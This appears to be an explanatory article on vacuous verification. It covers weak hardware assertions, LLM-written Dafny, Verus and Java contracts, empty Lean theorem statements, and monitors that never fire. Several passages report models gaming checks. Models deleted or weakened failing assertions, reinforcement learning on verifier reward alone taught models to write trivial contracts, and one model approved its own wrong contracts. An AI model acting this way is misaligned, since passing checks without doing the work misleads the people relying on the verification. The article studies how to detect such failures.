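| VGA (display controller) | 2 | 90% |
| UART receiver (serial port) | 1 | 90% |
| Full UART | 1 | 90% |
| SDRAM (memory controller) | 4 | 36.8% |

Four of the seven designs had their best result in the first round, before the model had seen any surviving mutants. The high scores are therefore mostly evidence that GPT-5.4's first drafts were good at catching these mutants. Only FFT and VGA show successful refinement.

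SDRAM stayed low because the system uses bounded model checking, which examines only a fixed number of clock cycles from the start, in this case 500, and some mutants change timing settings whose effects appear later. Suppose a memory controller must refresh its memory every 750 cycles, and a mutant changes this to 7,500. Neither version refreshes anything in the first 500 cycles, so no assertion about the controller's behaviour could distinguish them there.

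Krishnamurthy and colleagues group such mutants with "true equivalents", like those that change only code the compiler leaves out. This is reasonable for deciding when to stop the loop, since more refinement would not help. But the timing mutants are equivalent only within 500 cycles, and in a real chip the slow refresh could lose data. The bound can also cause antecedent failure. An assertion about what happens after a refresh would pass here because no refresh occurs within those 500 cycles, and a witness check with the same bound would reveal the missing refresh.

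The kill rate applies to the whole set of assertions, so a vacuous assertion can go unnoticed among strong ones. Krishnamurthy and colleagues mention separate checks for strict vacuity but do not report how many assertions were vacuous. Mali and Karfa describe another system, AssertCoder, that scores each assertion by the mutants it detects and removes those that score zero. This finds assertions that check nothing, but a useful assertion could also score zero if no mutant happens to affect it.

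### When the model repairs a failed proof

Zheng, Imperial and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* that a system that mainly seeks successful proofs can favour weak or vacuous assertions. Nie and colleagues let five models revise their assertions for up to seven rounds on 40 modules, and the models tended to resolve failures by deleting or weakening the assertions that had failed. This raised the share of successful proofs but sometimes lowered the share of faults detected from one round to the next.

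The loop still helped overall. The share of assertions proven non-vacuously rose by an average of 21.1 percentage points, and fault detection by 10.6. The feedback also covered undetected faults and unused parts of the design, so deleting assertions could not satisfy every criterion.

Suppose the request property fails because the design sometimes ignores a request. A model might add a condition:

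AG(req ∧ ready → AF grant)

This repair is sensible if the specification requires grants only when the system is ready. But if the design turns ready off whenever a request arrives, the two signals are never on together and the new property holds by antecedent failure. The old witness formula, EF req, still holds, so the tool must check EF(req ∧ ready) instead. If the model deletes the property, there is no antecedent left to check, and only a mutant that ignores requests can reveal the loss.

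## Verified programs whose contracts say little

Programmers can also prove, one function at a time, that software meets a formal contract. The proof covers only what the contract specifies, so wrong code can also pass if the contract specifies little. Language models have written many such contracts, especially when a successful proof was the only requirement.

### How a verifier proves a contract

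Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus is a verifier for programs written in Rust. In both, `requires` introduces a precondition and `ensures` introduces a postcondition. This Dafny function should return the largest number in a list, but its body is wrong:

```dafny
method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
  requires |nums| > 0
  ensures result in nums
  ensures forall j :: 0 <= j < |nums| ==> nums[j] <= result
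{
  result := 0;
}
```

The precondition requires a list with at least one number. The postconditions require that the result is in the list and that no number in the list is larger.

The verifier translates the code and the contract into logical formulas and passes them to Z3, a solver that looks for values that make a set of formulas true. In effect, it asks Z3 for a list and a result that meet three conditions:

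1. The precondition holds.
2. The result is what the body computes, in this case 0.
3. At least one postcondition is false.

The list [7] meets all three, because 0 is not in it, so the verifier rejects the function. If no values met them, Z3 would return "unsatisfiable", which would prove that the function meets its contract for every permitted input. According to *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026), Verus accepts a function only if Z3 returns this result for every query about it.

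A correct body needs a loop, which may run any number of times:

```dafny
  result := nums[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < |nums|
    invariant 1 <= i <= |nums|
    invariant result in nums
    invariant forall j :: 0 <= j < i ==> nums[j] <= result
  {
    if nums[i] > result { result := nums[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
```

The verifier proves that the invariants hold before the loop starts, and that if they hold before a pass through the loop, they also hold after it. The last invariant is that no number seen so far is larger than the result. When the loop ends, the numbers seen so far are the whole list, so the postconditions follow. The verifier uses other queries to prove that the code never reads past the end of the list and that the loop finishes.

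### Weaker contracts for the same function

Without the two postconditions, nothing can meet condition 3, because there is no postcondition that could be false. The verifier then accepts the body that always returns 0. The proof still shows that the function finishes without an invalid read, but nothing about the value it returns.

Such a contract is also useless to the rest of the program. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (Faria, Trigo and colleagues, 2026) explains that Dafny checks a call using only the called function's contract, not its body. Code that calls `Max` therefore could not prove anything about the number it receives, even if the body were correct.

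A contract can also have a postcondition that accepts wrong answers. In an example from *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026), the contract for a function that should return the largest number in a list requires only that the result be at least 0. A function that always returns 0 satisfies this contract, even though the correct result for [5, 3, 7] is 7. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi, 2026) calls a postcondition full if it accepts every correct output and rejects every wrong one, and partial if it also accepts some wrong ones. Its example of a partial postcondition requires only that the result be in the list, so it also accepts the smallest number.

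The table shows what the verifier would decide for three bodies, assuming suitable invariants:

| The body returns | No postcondition | `result >= 0` | `result in nums` | Full contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always 0 | verified | verified | rejected | rejected |
| the smallest number | verified | rejected | verified | rejected |
| the largest number | verified | rejected | verified | verified |

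The contract `result >= 0` is wrong as well as weak. The largest number in [−5, −3] is −3, so the verifier rejects the correct body and accepts the one that always returns 0. A tool that revised the code until it verified would turn a correct program into an incorrect one.

### How many verified programs have a postcondition

Vempaty and colleagues counted postconditions in programs from a system that other researchers had proposed in 2025. In it, a language model writes a program in Dafny, the verifier checks it and a compiler translates it into Python. Vempaty and colleagues rebuilt the system with Claude Opus 4.7 and made ten attempts at each problem in three collections of short programming exercises. They report the results at three levels:

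| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Level 1: the program verifies | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Level 2: it has a postcondition (share of verified) | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Level 3: a postcondition is tied to the specification (share of verified) | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

Of the 1,625 HumanEval programs that verified, only 86 had any postcondition.

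Level 3 uses what the paper calls the ensures-binding gate. It assumes that a separate specification file S defines named predicates and functions, such as one that states what a correct maximum is. Let E₁ to Eₙ be the program's postconditions, Ids(Eᵢ) the names that appear in Eᵢ, and Preds(S) the names that S defines. The gate accepts the program if

n ≥ 1 ∧ ∃i, ∃p ∈ Preds(S) : p ∈ Ids(Eᵢ)

The gate requires that there be at least one postcondition and that at least one postcondition use a name from the specification. The condition n ≥ 1 is redundant, because the second requirement already fails when there are no postconditions. If the gate instead required every postcondition to use such a name, n ≥ 1 would be needed, because without it a program with no postconditions would pass, like the empty ledger.

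The gate takes less than 10 milliseconds per component because, like a linter, it only reads the syntax tree. It would therefore accept a postcondition that uses a predicate defined as "true", and reject the full contract for `Max` shown above, which spells out its conditions instead of naming a predicate. This means the 1.9% doesn't measure how many programs have a meaningful contract. The 5.3% is more informative, because the remaining 94.7% specify nothing about their results.

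These figures also don't show how often Opus 4.7 omits postconditions when asked for them. The prompt, which Vempaty and colleagues copied from the original system, contained an example program without postconditions. That program listed its expected results in `expect` statements, which Dafny assumes to be true during the proof and checks only when the program runs. The model followed the example. Most of its code was right, and 92.6% of the HumanEval attempts passed the benchmark's basic tests. Vempaty and colleagues blame the metric, since "99.1% verified" sounds like a claim that the answers are correct.

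Programs with a postcondition passed the tests less often than those without one, by 14 percentage points on HumanEval. The model may have written more contracts for harder problems, so this gap doesn't mean that writing contracts makes code worse.

Vempaty and colleagues also built a system of their own, VCG, that enforces the gate. Before they added it, about 27% of the components that verified would have failed. They then had VCG produce Rust programs in which every component had a proof and passed the gate, and ran hidden tests on them:

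| | MBPP-Rust | VeriContest |
|---|---|---|
| Fully verified programs | 1,080 | 1,545 |
| Failed hidden tests | 124 (11.5%) | 229 (14.8%) |

A contract that leaves out part of the requirement is an obvious explanation for these failures, but mistakes in the translation into Rust, in the code that connects a program to its tests, or in the tests themselves could also have caused them. Vempaty and colleagues do not say how many failures each cause produced.

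### Testing contracts on wrong outputs

A tester can check a postcondition more directly by giving it an output known to be wrong. For the list [5, 3, 7], the correct result of `Max` is 7. If the tester changes the result to 0, the full contract rejects it, but `result >= 0` accepts it. This is mutation testing applied to the output instead of the code, and it requires no new proof of the program.

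Post2Exe, a check from the VeriContest benchmark, translates a postcondition into ordinary code and runs it on correct and wrong outputs. Vempaty and colleagues applied the benchmark's full set of checks to the 1,316 VeriContest programs that had verified and passed the hidden tests. Only 535 (41%) met all the criteria, one of which was that the precondition be equivalent to the reference. The paper does not report how many of the other 781 had a weak postcondition, so the share that failed for that reason is at most 59%.

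*Spec-Harness* does something similar for contracts on Java methods, but uses the verifier. It replaces the method's body with a stub that fixes one input and one output. The verifier then tries to prove that the contract accepts this pair and, separately, that the contract rejects it. If neither proof succeeds, *Spec-Harness* does not count the pair, because a failed proof may only mean that the verifier stopped before finding a proof.

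The study applied this test to 14,936 contracts that had passed verification. Six language models, most of them now old, wrote about 95% of the contracts, and two rule-based tools produced the rest. The results were poor:

- 22.7% had no postcondition, and more than half of these had no contract of any kind.
- 18.9% accepted every correct output but rejected fewer than a quarter of the wrong ones.
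- Only 35.6% gave the right verdict on at least three quarters of the correct outputs and at least three quarters of the wrong ones.

In one example, a method swaps the case of a letter and leaves other characters alone. The model's contract required only that a lowercase letter become some capital letter, so turning "a" into "Q" would satisfy it. It allowed any result for an uppercase letter. Its precondition also needlessly excluded characters such as "+", which the method handles correctly.

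A precondition can make the whole contract vacuous. Houdini, one of the two rule-based tools, starts with many candidate conditions and removes those that the verifier disproves. The verifier assumes preconditions are true, so it never disproves them, and contradictory ones accumulate. In 90.7% of Houdini's verified contracts with a postcondition, the precondition rejected every valid input in the tests. If no input can satisfy the precondition, condition 1 of the query never holds and any body verifies, which is the software version of antecedent failure. On one of the study's two benchmarks, Houdini verified 94% of the methods, more than any language model, but only 2% of the methods got a contract that did well at both accepting correct outputs and rejecting wrong ones.

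Coding agents wrote stronger contracts when they could see their *Spec-Harness* scores while working. The table shows the share of tasks that ended with a verified contract scoring at least 75% on both correct and wrong outputs in final tests on data the agents had not seen.

| Agent | Benchmark | Verifier only | Verifier and scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol | SpecGenBench | 60% | 75% |
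| Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol | FormalBench | 25% | 41% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | SpecGenBench | 52% | 62% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | FormalBench | 23% | 28% |

The last of these gains was not statistically significant. Claude Code also verified fewer contracts overall when it had the scores, and its verification rate on FormalBench fell from 68% to 45%. A stronger postcondition is harder to prove, and the agents had only ten tool calls per task.

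### Ordinary tests as a check on contracts

Faria and colleagues use ordinary tests to find weak contracts. Dafny can check a test's assertion by proof, without running anything:

```dafny
var m := Max([5, 3, 7]);
assert m == 7;
```

The verifier uses only the contract of `Max`, so it can prove the assertion only if the contract rules out every other answer. The proof fails if the contract has no postcondition, or only `result >= 0` or `result in nums`, even if the body is correct. The proof can succeed with the full contract, though the verifier may need an extra assertion as a hint.

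The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 write contracts and proofs for 110 small Dafny programs that came with such tests. The two models together solved 98.2% of them within eight attempts. The researchers also examined 165 failed attempts by Opus 4.5. In seven, the function verified and only the tests revealed a weak or missing postcondition. In one case, a search function should have returned −1 for a missing value, but its contract allowed any negative number.

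The final contracts were much better than those in the *Spec-Harness* study. Faria and colleagues judged 106 of the 110 logically equivalent to contracts written by experts, and none of the other four had a weak postcondition. The models were newer and also received a description of each program and tests that a weak contract could not pass. The *Spec-Harness* study had removed even the descriptive names from its Java methods.

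One of the four exceptions had a postcondition that was too strong, and the other three had preconditions that were too weak. Faria and colleagues found these faults by comparing the contracts by hand with the experts' versions. Negative tests, which the verifier should be unable to prove, can also expose them. For example, if a search may return any position where a value occurs, the verifier should fail to prove an assertion that it returns the first one. If the proof succeeds, the postcondition is stronger than the description. Another negative test calls a function with an input that its precondition should forbid. When the researchers used such tests on the four programs and gave Opus 4.5 the resulting error messages, it produced correct contracts for all of them. However, negative assertions cannot expose a weak postcondition, because the verifier can prove fewer assertions from a weaker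 contract.

Tests that rely on proofs can also make good contracts look bad. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested contracts for the 164 HumanEval problems in Rocq, a system for writing machine-checked proofs. A language model had to prove that each contract accepted the correct outputs, and then looked for wrong outputs that the contract also accepted. The best model's contracts passed for 28% of the problems and the worst model's for 1%. But when the researchers tested their own carefully reviewed contracts, the strongest prover could prove acceptance of all the correct outputs for only 30% of them. The low scores therefore largely reflect how hard the proofs were.

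### Contracts written from a problem description

In the *Spec-Harness* study, the models wrote contracts for existing code. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents only a description in words. Its 581 problems come from Codeforces, a programming contest site. For each problem, the agent writes a precondition and a postcondition for Verus, and the benchmark tests them on valid inputs, invalid inputs, correct outputs and wrong outputs.

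If the verifier cannot determine whether the contract accepts a case, the benchmark translates the contract into Rust code and runs it. This avoids most of the difficulty the Rocq study had with proofs.

Most of the wrong outputs come from "hacks", inputs that contestants wrote to break each other's programs. A successful hack makes a program give a realistic wrong answer, which the postcondition should reject.

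The table shows how the results change when the tests include invalid inputs and wrong outputs:

| Model | Accepts all valid inputs and correct outputs | Also rejects all invalid inputs and wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |

Almost a fifth of GPT-5.3-Codex's contracts accepted everything they should but also something they should not. The agents had three sample cases for each problem, all examples of correct behaviour, so the samples could show that a contract was too strict but not that it was too weak.

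In one example from the paper, the task is to find the first position of a number in a sorted list. The postcondition requires that the number occur at the returned position, but not that this position be the first. For the list [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] and the number 20, the contract accepts position 3 as well as position 1, counting from 0.

The difficulty of the problems does not explain most of these mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a wrong contract, and found that it could solve 153 of them in Python. The model was also unreliable at reviewing its own contracts, approving 49 (26%) of 191 that the tests had shown to be wrong. Newer models may do better.

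### Mutants of verified code

Another way to test a contract is to change the code and verify it again, as hardware engineers do with chip designs.

Philipp did this with programs written by AI agents, mostly Claude Opus 5.5. When a solver answers "unsatisfiable", it can supply a proof, and the agents wrote three Rust programs that check such proofs. Verus verified these checkers. An automatic tool then made 500 mutants of verified code from the checkers and 14 example programs. Eight did not compile. Of the other 492, 396 (80.5%) failed verification and 96 survived. An agent read the surviving mutants and classified them:

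| Why the mutant still verified | Mutants |
|---|---|
| It only rejects more proofs, which the contract allows | 32 |
| It changes code that reads untrusted proofs, whose output another part checks | 25 |
| The function has no postcondition, or one that the mutant satisfies | 19 |
| It behaves the same as the original | 10 |
| It changes the code that reports the verdict | 5 |
| It changes starting values that the specification leaves open | 5 |

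The 19 mutants in the third row provide the clearest examples of contracts that specify little. All of them were in example programs, not in the checkers.

The 32 mutants in the first row survived because a checker's contract deliberately does not require it to accept every valid proof. The contract requires only that if the checker accepts a proof, the original formulas have no solution. A checker that rejected everything would meet this contract, because the "if" condition would never be met. Philipp considers this acceptable because a wrong rejection only leaves a true answer unconfirmed, while a wrong acceptance would certify a false one. However, a checker that secretly rejected certain valid proofs would also pass verification. Philipp concludes that only reviewing the specification can close this gap, for example by requiring a second theorem about which proofs the checker must accept.

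The five mutants of the reporting code led the agents to extend the contracts to cover it. One version of a checker, with its exit calls swapped, had passed verification even though it printed "verified" for every proof it rejected. The checking had a strong contract, but the step that reported the result did not. With the extended contracts, verification caught all 23 mutants of that step. The functions that print the text are still outside the proof, so a separate tool checks them for changes.

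The classification's accuracy depends on how well the agent read the code. The agent argued that ten mutants were equivalent, but only six of them also went through a comparison with a second checker, which found no differences.

The 80.5% may also make the contracts look stronger than they are. A mutant counts as killed if verification fails for any reason, including a broken loop invariant or a possible invalid read. *Spec-Harness* examined another mutation score that counts kills this way, on a sample of Java contracts. Only 27% of the detections came from a postcondition that rejected the mutant. Another 32% were timeouts, and the rest were other verification failures in the altered code. For the method that swaps the case of letters, even an empty contract scored 9%. The tests of jsoup's `load` method had the same problem, since all of its mutants were killed by crashes. Removing the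 postconditions and rerunning the same mutants would show how many kills depend on them.

### Training with the verifier as the only reward

The studies of AI-written tests left open whether rewarding models for passing leads them to write weak checks. For contracts, *Re:Form* (Yan, Che and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence. The researchers trained open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to add contracts to existing Dafny code, first on examples and then by reinforcement learning, where they compared different rewards.

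One version rewarded a model if its output compiled and the verifier accepted it. During training, the share of outputs that verified rose, but the share of contracts at least as strong as a reference contract kept falling. The model had learned to leave out clauses it could not prove and to write trivial ones.

Yan and colleagues then added a reward for contracts at least as strong as the reference. Let R be the reference contract and G the generated one. The verifier has to prove two implications:

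R_pre ⇒ G_pre

R_pre ⇒ (G_post ⇒ R_post)

The first is that the new contract permits every input that the reference permits. The second is that, on those inputs, the reference also accepts any result that the new postcondition accepts.

The full contract for `Max` shows how this blocks the shortcuts. If the model drops the postconditions, G_post is always true, so the second implication holds only if every result is the maximum. The list [7] with the result 0 is a counterexample. The same counterexample rules out the postcondition `result >= 0`. If the model adds a precondition that no list can satisfy, G_pre is always false, so the first implication fails for every non-empty list.

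With the extra reward, contract quality improved instead of falling, though the verification rate was slightly lower. The gains also carried over to harder programs that combined several functions. On these, the largest model's verification rate rose from 8.3% before reinforcement learning to 14.0% after it.

The extra reward depends on the quality of the reference contracts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote them, and the verifier confirmed only that they matched the code. If a reference contract specifies only the length of a list, a generated contract that specifies the same earns the full reward. The reward also cannot reveal a bug in the code, because both contracts describe what the code does, and a contract that accurately describes buggy behavior still passes verification.

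## Machine-checked theorems with empty statements

In Lean, a language for writing mathematical statements and their proofs, a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. A proof that passes establishes the formal statement. However, The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that Lean cannot determine whether that statement is the one its author intended.

A vacuous theorem statement is harder to notice than a false one because it is easy to prove, while a false one can't be proved. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a false version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement compiles, but no proof of it will.

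### How a statement can be empty

The simplest cause is a set of hypotheses that contradict each other:

```lean
theorem anything (n : ℕ) (small : n < 3) (large : n > 5) : n = 100 := by
  omega
```

In words, if a natural number is below 3 and above 5, then it is 100. The command `omega` runs a Lean arithmetic procedure, which proves the theorem by finding the contradiction between the two hypotheses. Any conclusion follows from a contradiction, as with antecedent failure in hardware properties.

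*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a faulty problem in CombiBench, a benchmark of 100 combinatorics problems. The problem is about an infinite word that repeats with minimal period N. To express "minimal", the Lean version assumed that no number smaller than N is a period. But 0 is smaller than N, and shifting a word by 0 letters never changes it, so 0 counts as a period in Lean. No word could satisfy the hypotheses, so the theorem had a trivial proof until the benchmark's maintainers corrected the statement.

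A statement can also be empty because of a definition or because its domain has no members:

```lean
def IsPrime (n : ℕ) : Prop := True
theorem all_prime (n : ℕ) : IsPrime n := trivial

theorem no_members (x : Fin 0) : 2 + 2 = 5 := x.elim0
```

The definition of `IsPrime` makes every number prime, so `all_prime` is true by construction. The last theorem is about members of `Fin 0`, the natural numbers below 0, and it holds for all of them because there are none. *Lean-GAP* (2026), a dataset of graduate algebra problems, used simple text patterns to find such statements in machine-written translations, and found 14 that defined a central concept as "true". A reader who looks only at the theorem would miss this fault, which is in the definition.

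### Errors in benchmark statements

An, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Ground False*, audited 367 statements from ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate exercises translated into Lean. They found 204 (56%) unfaithful to the exercise. Of these, 104 were mathematically false, and the other 100 were not false but still differed from the exercise. The audit also compared the logical strength of each statement with that of its exercise:

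| The Lean statement is | Statements |
|---|---|
| faithful | 163 |
| stronger than the exercise | 75 |
| weaker than the exercise | 55 |
| different, but neither stronger nor weaker | 64 |
| based on an ambiguous or wrong exercise | 10 |

Any vacuous statements would be among the 55 weaker ones, since a vacuous statement requires less than the exercise does. Most of the 55 are probably not vacuous, because a statement that leaves out half of a two-part exercise is also weaker. An and colleagues applied the same procedure to six other benchmarks and found that 4.8% to 60.0% of the statements were unfaithful, depending on the benchmark. They attribute this variation mainly to how the benchmarks were curated.

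Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checkers on 13 versions of five benchmarks and confirmed 398 faults by machine. Half (199) were axioms, which let a solver cite a claim instead of proving it, and 79 were statements with a counterexample. Contradictory hypotheses can therefore account for only a minority of the faults.

Many false statements remain in these benchmarks because their creators published the statements without proofs. If every theorem in a library has a valid proof, none of the theorems is false, but some may still be vacuous or weak.

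### Replacing the goal

Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, built a vacuity check while using AI agents to create such a library, a Lean version of the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions. The check has two steps:

1. Try to prove the theorem by trivial methods, such as `rfl`, which proves that something equals itself, or `simp`, which simplifies expressions. If one succeeds, flag the theorem.
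2. Take the finished proof, replace the theorem's conclusion (its goal) with an opaque proposition called `VacQ`, and compile the result. If it compiles, flag the theorem.

"Opaque" means that Lean knows nothing about `VacQ` except that it is a proposition. The contradictory example still compiles after the replacement:

```lean
opaque VacQ : Prop
theorem anything_test (n : ℕ) (small : n < 3) (large : n > 5) : VacQ := by
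  omega
```

Because `VacQ` has no content, the proof cannot depend on the goal's content. The same argument would prove any goal, including "false", so the hypotheses contradict each other. Hardware engineers use the same idea when they replace part of a property with "false" and repeat the verification. In Lean, this conclusion requires first ruling out an unfinished proof, which may contain `sorry`, a placeholder that fits any goal.

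The replacement test can miss a contradiction if the proof uses its goal:

```lean
theorem missed (n : ℕ) (small : n < 3) (large : n > 5) : n ≤ 3 :=
  Nat.le_of_lt small
```

This proof applies a rule that turns n < 3 into n ≤ 3. The rule cannot produce `VacQ`, so the altered theorem doesn't compile and the test reports no problem, even though the hypotheses are still contradictory. If the proof had used `omega`, the test would have caught the problem, because `omega` would have found the contradiction when it ran again. So the result depends on how the proof is written. The test also misses `all_prime`, whose proof works only if the goal reduces to "true".

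Another approach, used by one of Ammanamanchi and colleagues' checkers, is to search directly for a contradiction among the hypotheses. This works even on statements that have no proof yet. Finding a contradiction proves that the theorem is vacuous, but a failed search does not show that the hypotheses are consistent.

### The zeros of a Fresnel integral

Mei and Douglas added the vacuity check because of a mistake about the Fresnel integral C(z), a function used in optics. C(z) equals 0 at infinitely many points x + iy where both x and y are positive. The reference work numbers these zeros by increasing absolute value and gives approximate formulas for their positions. The Lean statement assumed that a sequence contained all these zeros and that their x values increased along the sequence.

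No sequence can meet both assumptions. Later zeros lie further to the right and closer to the horizontal axis. The approximate formulas put the first near 1.73 + 0.31i and the 25th near 9.95 + 0.11i. The function also has a mirror symmetry that swaps x and y, so there are zeros near 0.31 + 1.73i and 0.11 + 9.95i, and others with real parts arbitrarily close to 0. A sequence with increasing real parts would have to start with the smallest real part, which does not exist.

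The theorem's proof compiled, and the statement had passed a language-model review for faithfulness, in which one model translated the Lean code back into English and another compared the English with the source. Of the methods compared below, only the vacuity check flagged the statement. But Mei and Douglas first found the contradiction by reviewing the proof and then designed the check with this case in mind, so the case does not show how often the check would find an unknown error.

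### Fewer accepted errors, more false alarms

The full method combines the vacuity check with language-model review and a numerical check, which evaluates formulas at sample points. It accepts a statement only if none of the three flags it. Mei and Douglas compared it with a single judgement by GPT-5.5 on three datasets: FLMF, drawn mainly from their own library, ProofNet with the labels from *Ground False*, and Beyond Compilation, a set of graduate-level problems. Their main measure is

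accepted-error rate = (incorrect statements accepted) / (all statements accepted)

| | FLMF | Beyond Compilation | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct / incorrect statements | 182 / 289 | 245 / 106 | 163 / 204 |
| Accepted-error rate, full method | 4.8% | 1.9% | 9.2% |
| Accepted-error rate, GPT-5.5 | 15.7% | 4.4% | 14.8% |
| Correct statements flagged, full method | 45.1% | 38.4% | 14.7% |
| Correct statements flagged, GPT-5.5 | 17.6% | 11.4% | 8.0% |

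On FLMF, the full method accepted 105 statements, five of them incorrect, while GPT-5.5 accepted 178, of which 28 were incorrect. The full method also flagged 82 correct statements, which a person or another agent had to review again. Strictness alone does not explain its lower error rate. LeanScorer, which has a model grade each part of a statement separately, flagged even more of the correct statements (54.4%), but 10.8% of the statements it accepted were incorrect.

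FLMF also favours the full method, because 76 of its 289 incorrect statements were mistakes that the numerical or vacuity check had already found during the project. The 4.8% would be lower in a library with fewer mistakes, since 61% of the FLMF statements are incorrect, many of them on purpose. The other two datasets are fairer evidence, and the full method had the lowest accepted-error rate on them too.

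Mei and Douglas did not measure the method without its vacuity check, but their counts show that the check added at most one catch in each dataset. In Beyond Compilation, language-model review alone caught 101 of the incorrect statements, and all three checks together caught 102. In ProofNet, the figures were 183 and 186, and the vacuity check flagged only one incorrect statement. Neither dataset has proofs, so only the search for trivial proofs could run, not the replacement of the goal.

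FLMF does not show a large contribution either. Mei and Douglas deliberately gave 20 of its statements impossible hypotheses. The vacuity check flagged none of them, probably because they had no finished proofs, while language-model review flagged all 20. Language models can therefore recognise obvious contradictions, and the check is more useful for subtle ones like the Fresnel case.

The vacuity check also raises many false alarms. On ProofNet, Beyond Compilation and RLM25, a set of statements from research projects, it raised 39 flags. Of these, 13 were on statements already labelled incorrect, five revealed defects in statements that the datasets treated as correct, and 21 were false alarms, which can occur because a correct theorem may have a short proof. The check requires no calls to a language model, though, so even an occasional discovery can justify running it. The numerical check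 cost about 20 cents per statement, but in Beyond Compilation it flagged 41 statements labelled correct, and expert review found defects in all of them.

### Checking the statement of a large theorem

A formal theorem may also be narrower than the result it accompanies. According to Xena, OpenAI published Lean code with 290 mathematical results in October 2026, and in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

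Large theorems are difficult to check because their meaning depends on many definitions. The company Axiom used AI to prove in Lean that every finite simple group, a basic building block of finite groups, is on a known list. The statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena calls the successful proof the strongest evidence that those definitions are right. The proof rules out a list that is missing a group, because the theorem would then be false and could not be proved. It does not rule out a faulty definition that lets extra groups onto the list, which would make the theorem weaker but still provable.

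Daura Serrano, Gohr and colleagues (2026) discuss the risk of vacuity in their own Lean code in *The LeBrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimensions up to 56*. They proved that certain curved spaces all belong to a known family. Their partial formalization has about 500 definitions and assumes up to 17 published results. The theorem would be vacuous if no space satisfied the definitions, or if one of the assumed results were false as written. Constructing one of the known spaces in Lean would rule out the first problem, as a witness formula rules out antecedent failure. They have not done this yet, but consider it one of their most important next steps.

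While the code still assumed 48 results, the researchers had a GPT-6 Astra agent spend several hours trying to use it to prove a stronger theorem than they thought possible, or to refute one of the assumptions. The agent did not prove the stronger theorem, but it found two faulty assumptions. One faithfully translated a mistake in the literature, and the other did not match its source. The researchers corrected both, then proved many of the remaining assumptions in Lean.

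The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge released in November 2026 had an advantage over these projects, because its formal statement already existed. The hypothesis is that every zero of the zeta function, apart from the known ones at negative even numbers, has real part 1/2. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described a formal version in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, more than a year earlier, so it was not written to suit this proof. The same project proved a classical theorem about prime numbers, which would probably have been impossible if the functions involved had been badly misdefined.

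The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted the statement. Volunteers then put it in a separate file that imports only Mathlib, so that nothing in Alpöge's 17 million lines could change its meaning. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in those lines was exactly this statement. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) compared the 8,322 compiled Mathlib files with the official copies and found them identical byte for byte. This rules out the possibility that the definition of the zeta function was altered while the statement stayed the same.

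## Monitors, graders and other standing checks

Standing checks run repeatedly on new inputs. Monitors track a running system, access policies determine which requests to allow, and graders score programs written by people or AI agents. A vacuous standing check is easy to overlook because it raises no alarms, refuses no requests or gives good marks, which are the results people hope for.

### How a standing check can be empty

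Each of these Python functions has a different fault:

```python
def too_many_failures(failed, total):
    return failed / total > 5          # meant 5%

def review_refund(amount):
    if amount > 100:
        return "ask a manager"
    if amount > 1000:
        return "refuse"
    return "approve"

def backup_is_good(backup, originals):
    return all(originals[name] == data
               for name, data in backup.items())

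def address_allowed(address):
    try:
        return address not in load_blocklist()
    except OSError:
        return True
```

The alarm in `too_many_failures` can never sound, because the share of failures is at most 1. In `review_refund`, the program never reaches the refusal, because the function has already returned for every amount above 100, which includes every amount above 1,000.

The third function compares each file in a backup with the original. It detects altered files but is vacuous for missing ones, so it accepts a backup that lacks half the files, or even an empty backup, just as the ledger gate accepted an empty ledger. The fourth function should reject addresses on a blocklist, but it allows every address if the program cannot read the list. This check may work for years and then become vacuous when somebody moves the blocklist file.

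*Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (Hill, 2026) cites a real case of a verifier accepting something without making a comparison. In 2022, cosign, a tool that verifies signed statements about software, could report success for a requested type of statement when no statement of that type was present.

### Why silence is ambiguous

A monitor that has raised no alarm for a year may be vacuous, or the system may have behaved well. Either would produce the same record, so a second year without alarms would not help decide between them.

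A planted violation, which is an event that the monitor should flag, helps reveal a vacuous monitor. If the monitor raises no alarm, it isn't working. The event is labelled so that nobody acts on it by mistake, and it is sent along the same route as real events because even a monitor with perfect rules is useless if it no longer receives any events.

Planting several violations also gives a rough estimate of how often the monitor misses them. If it catches all 20 violations drawn at random from one class, then with 95% confidence it misses at most 14% of that class. The estimate does not apply to other kinds of violation.

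Hill recounts how Ami and colleagues planted faults in Android apps to test tools that check for misuse of encryption. One of the tools, CryptoGuard, at first analysed only 871 of the 2,515 faulty versions, because it did not support apps with more than one code file. Its lack of warnings about the other 1,644 was therefore no evidence that they were safe.

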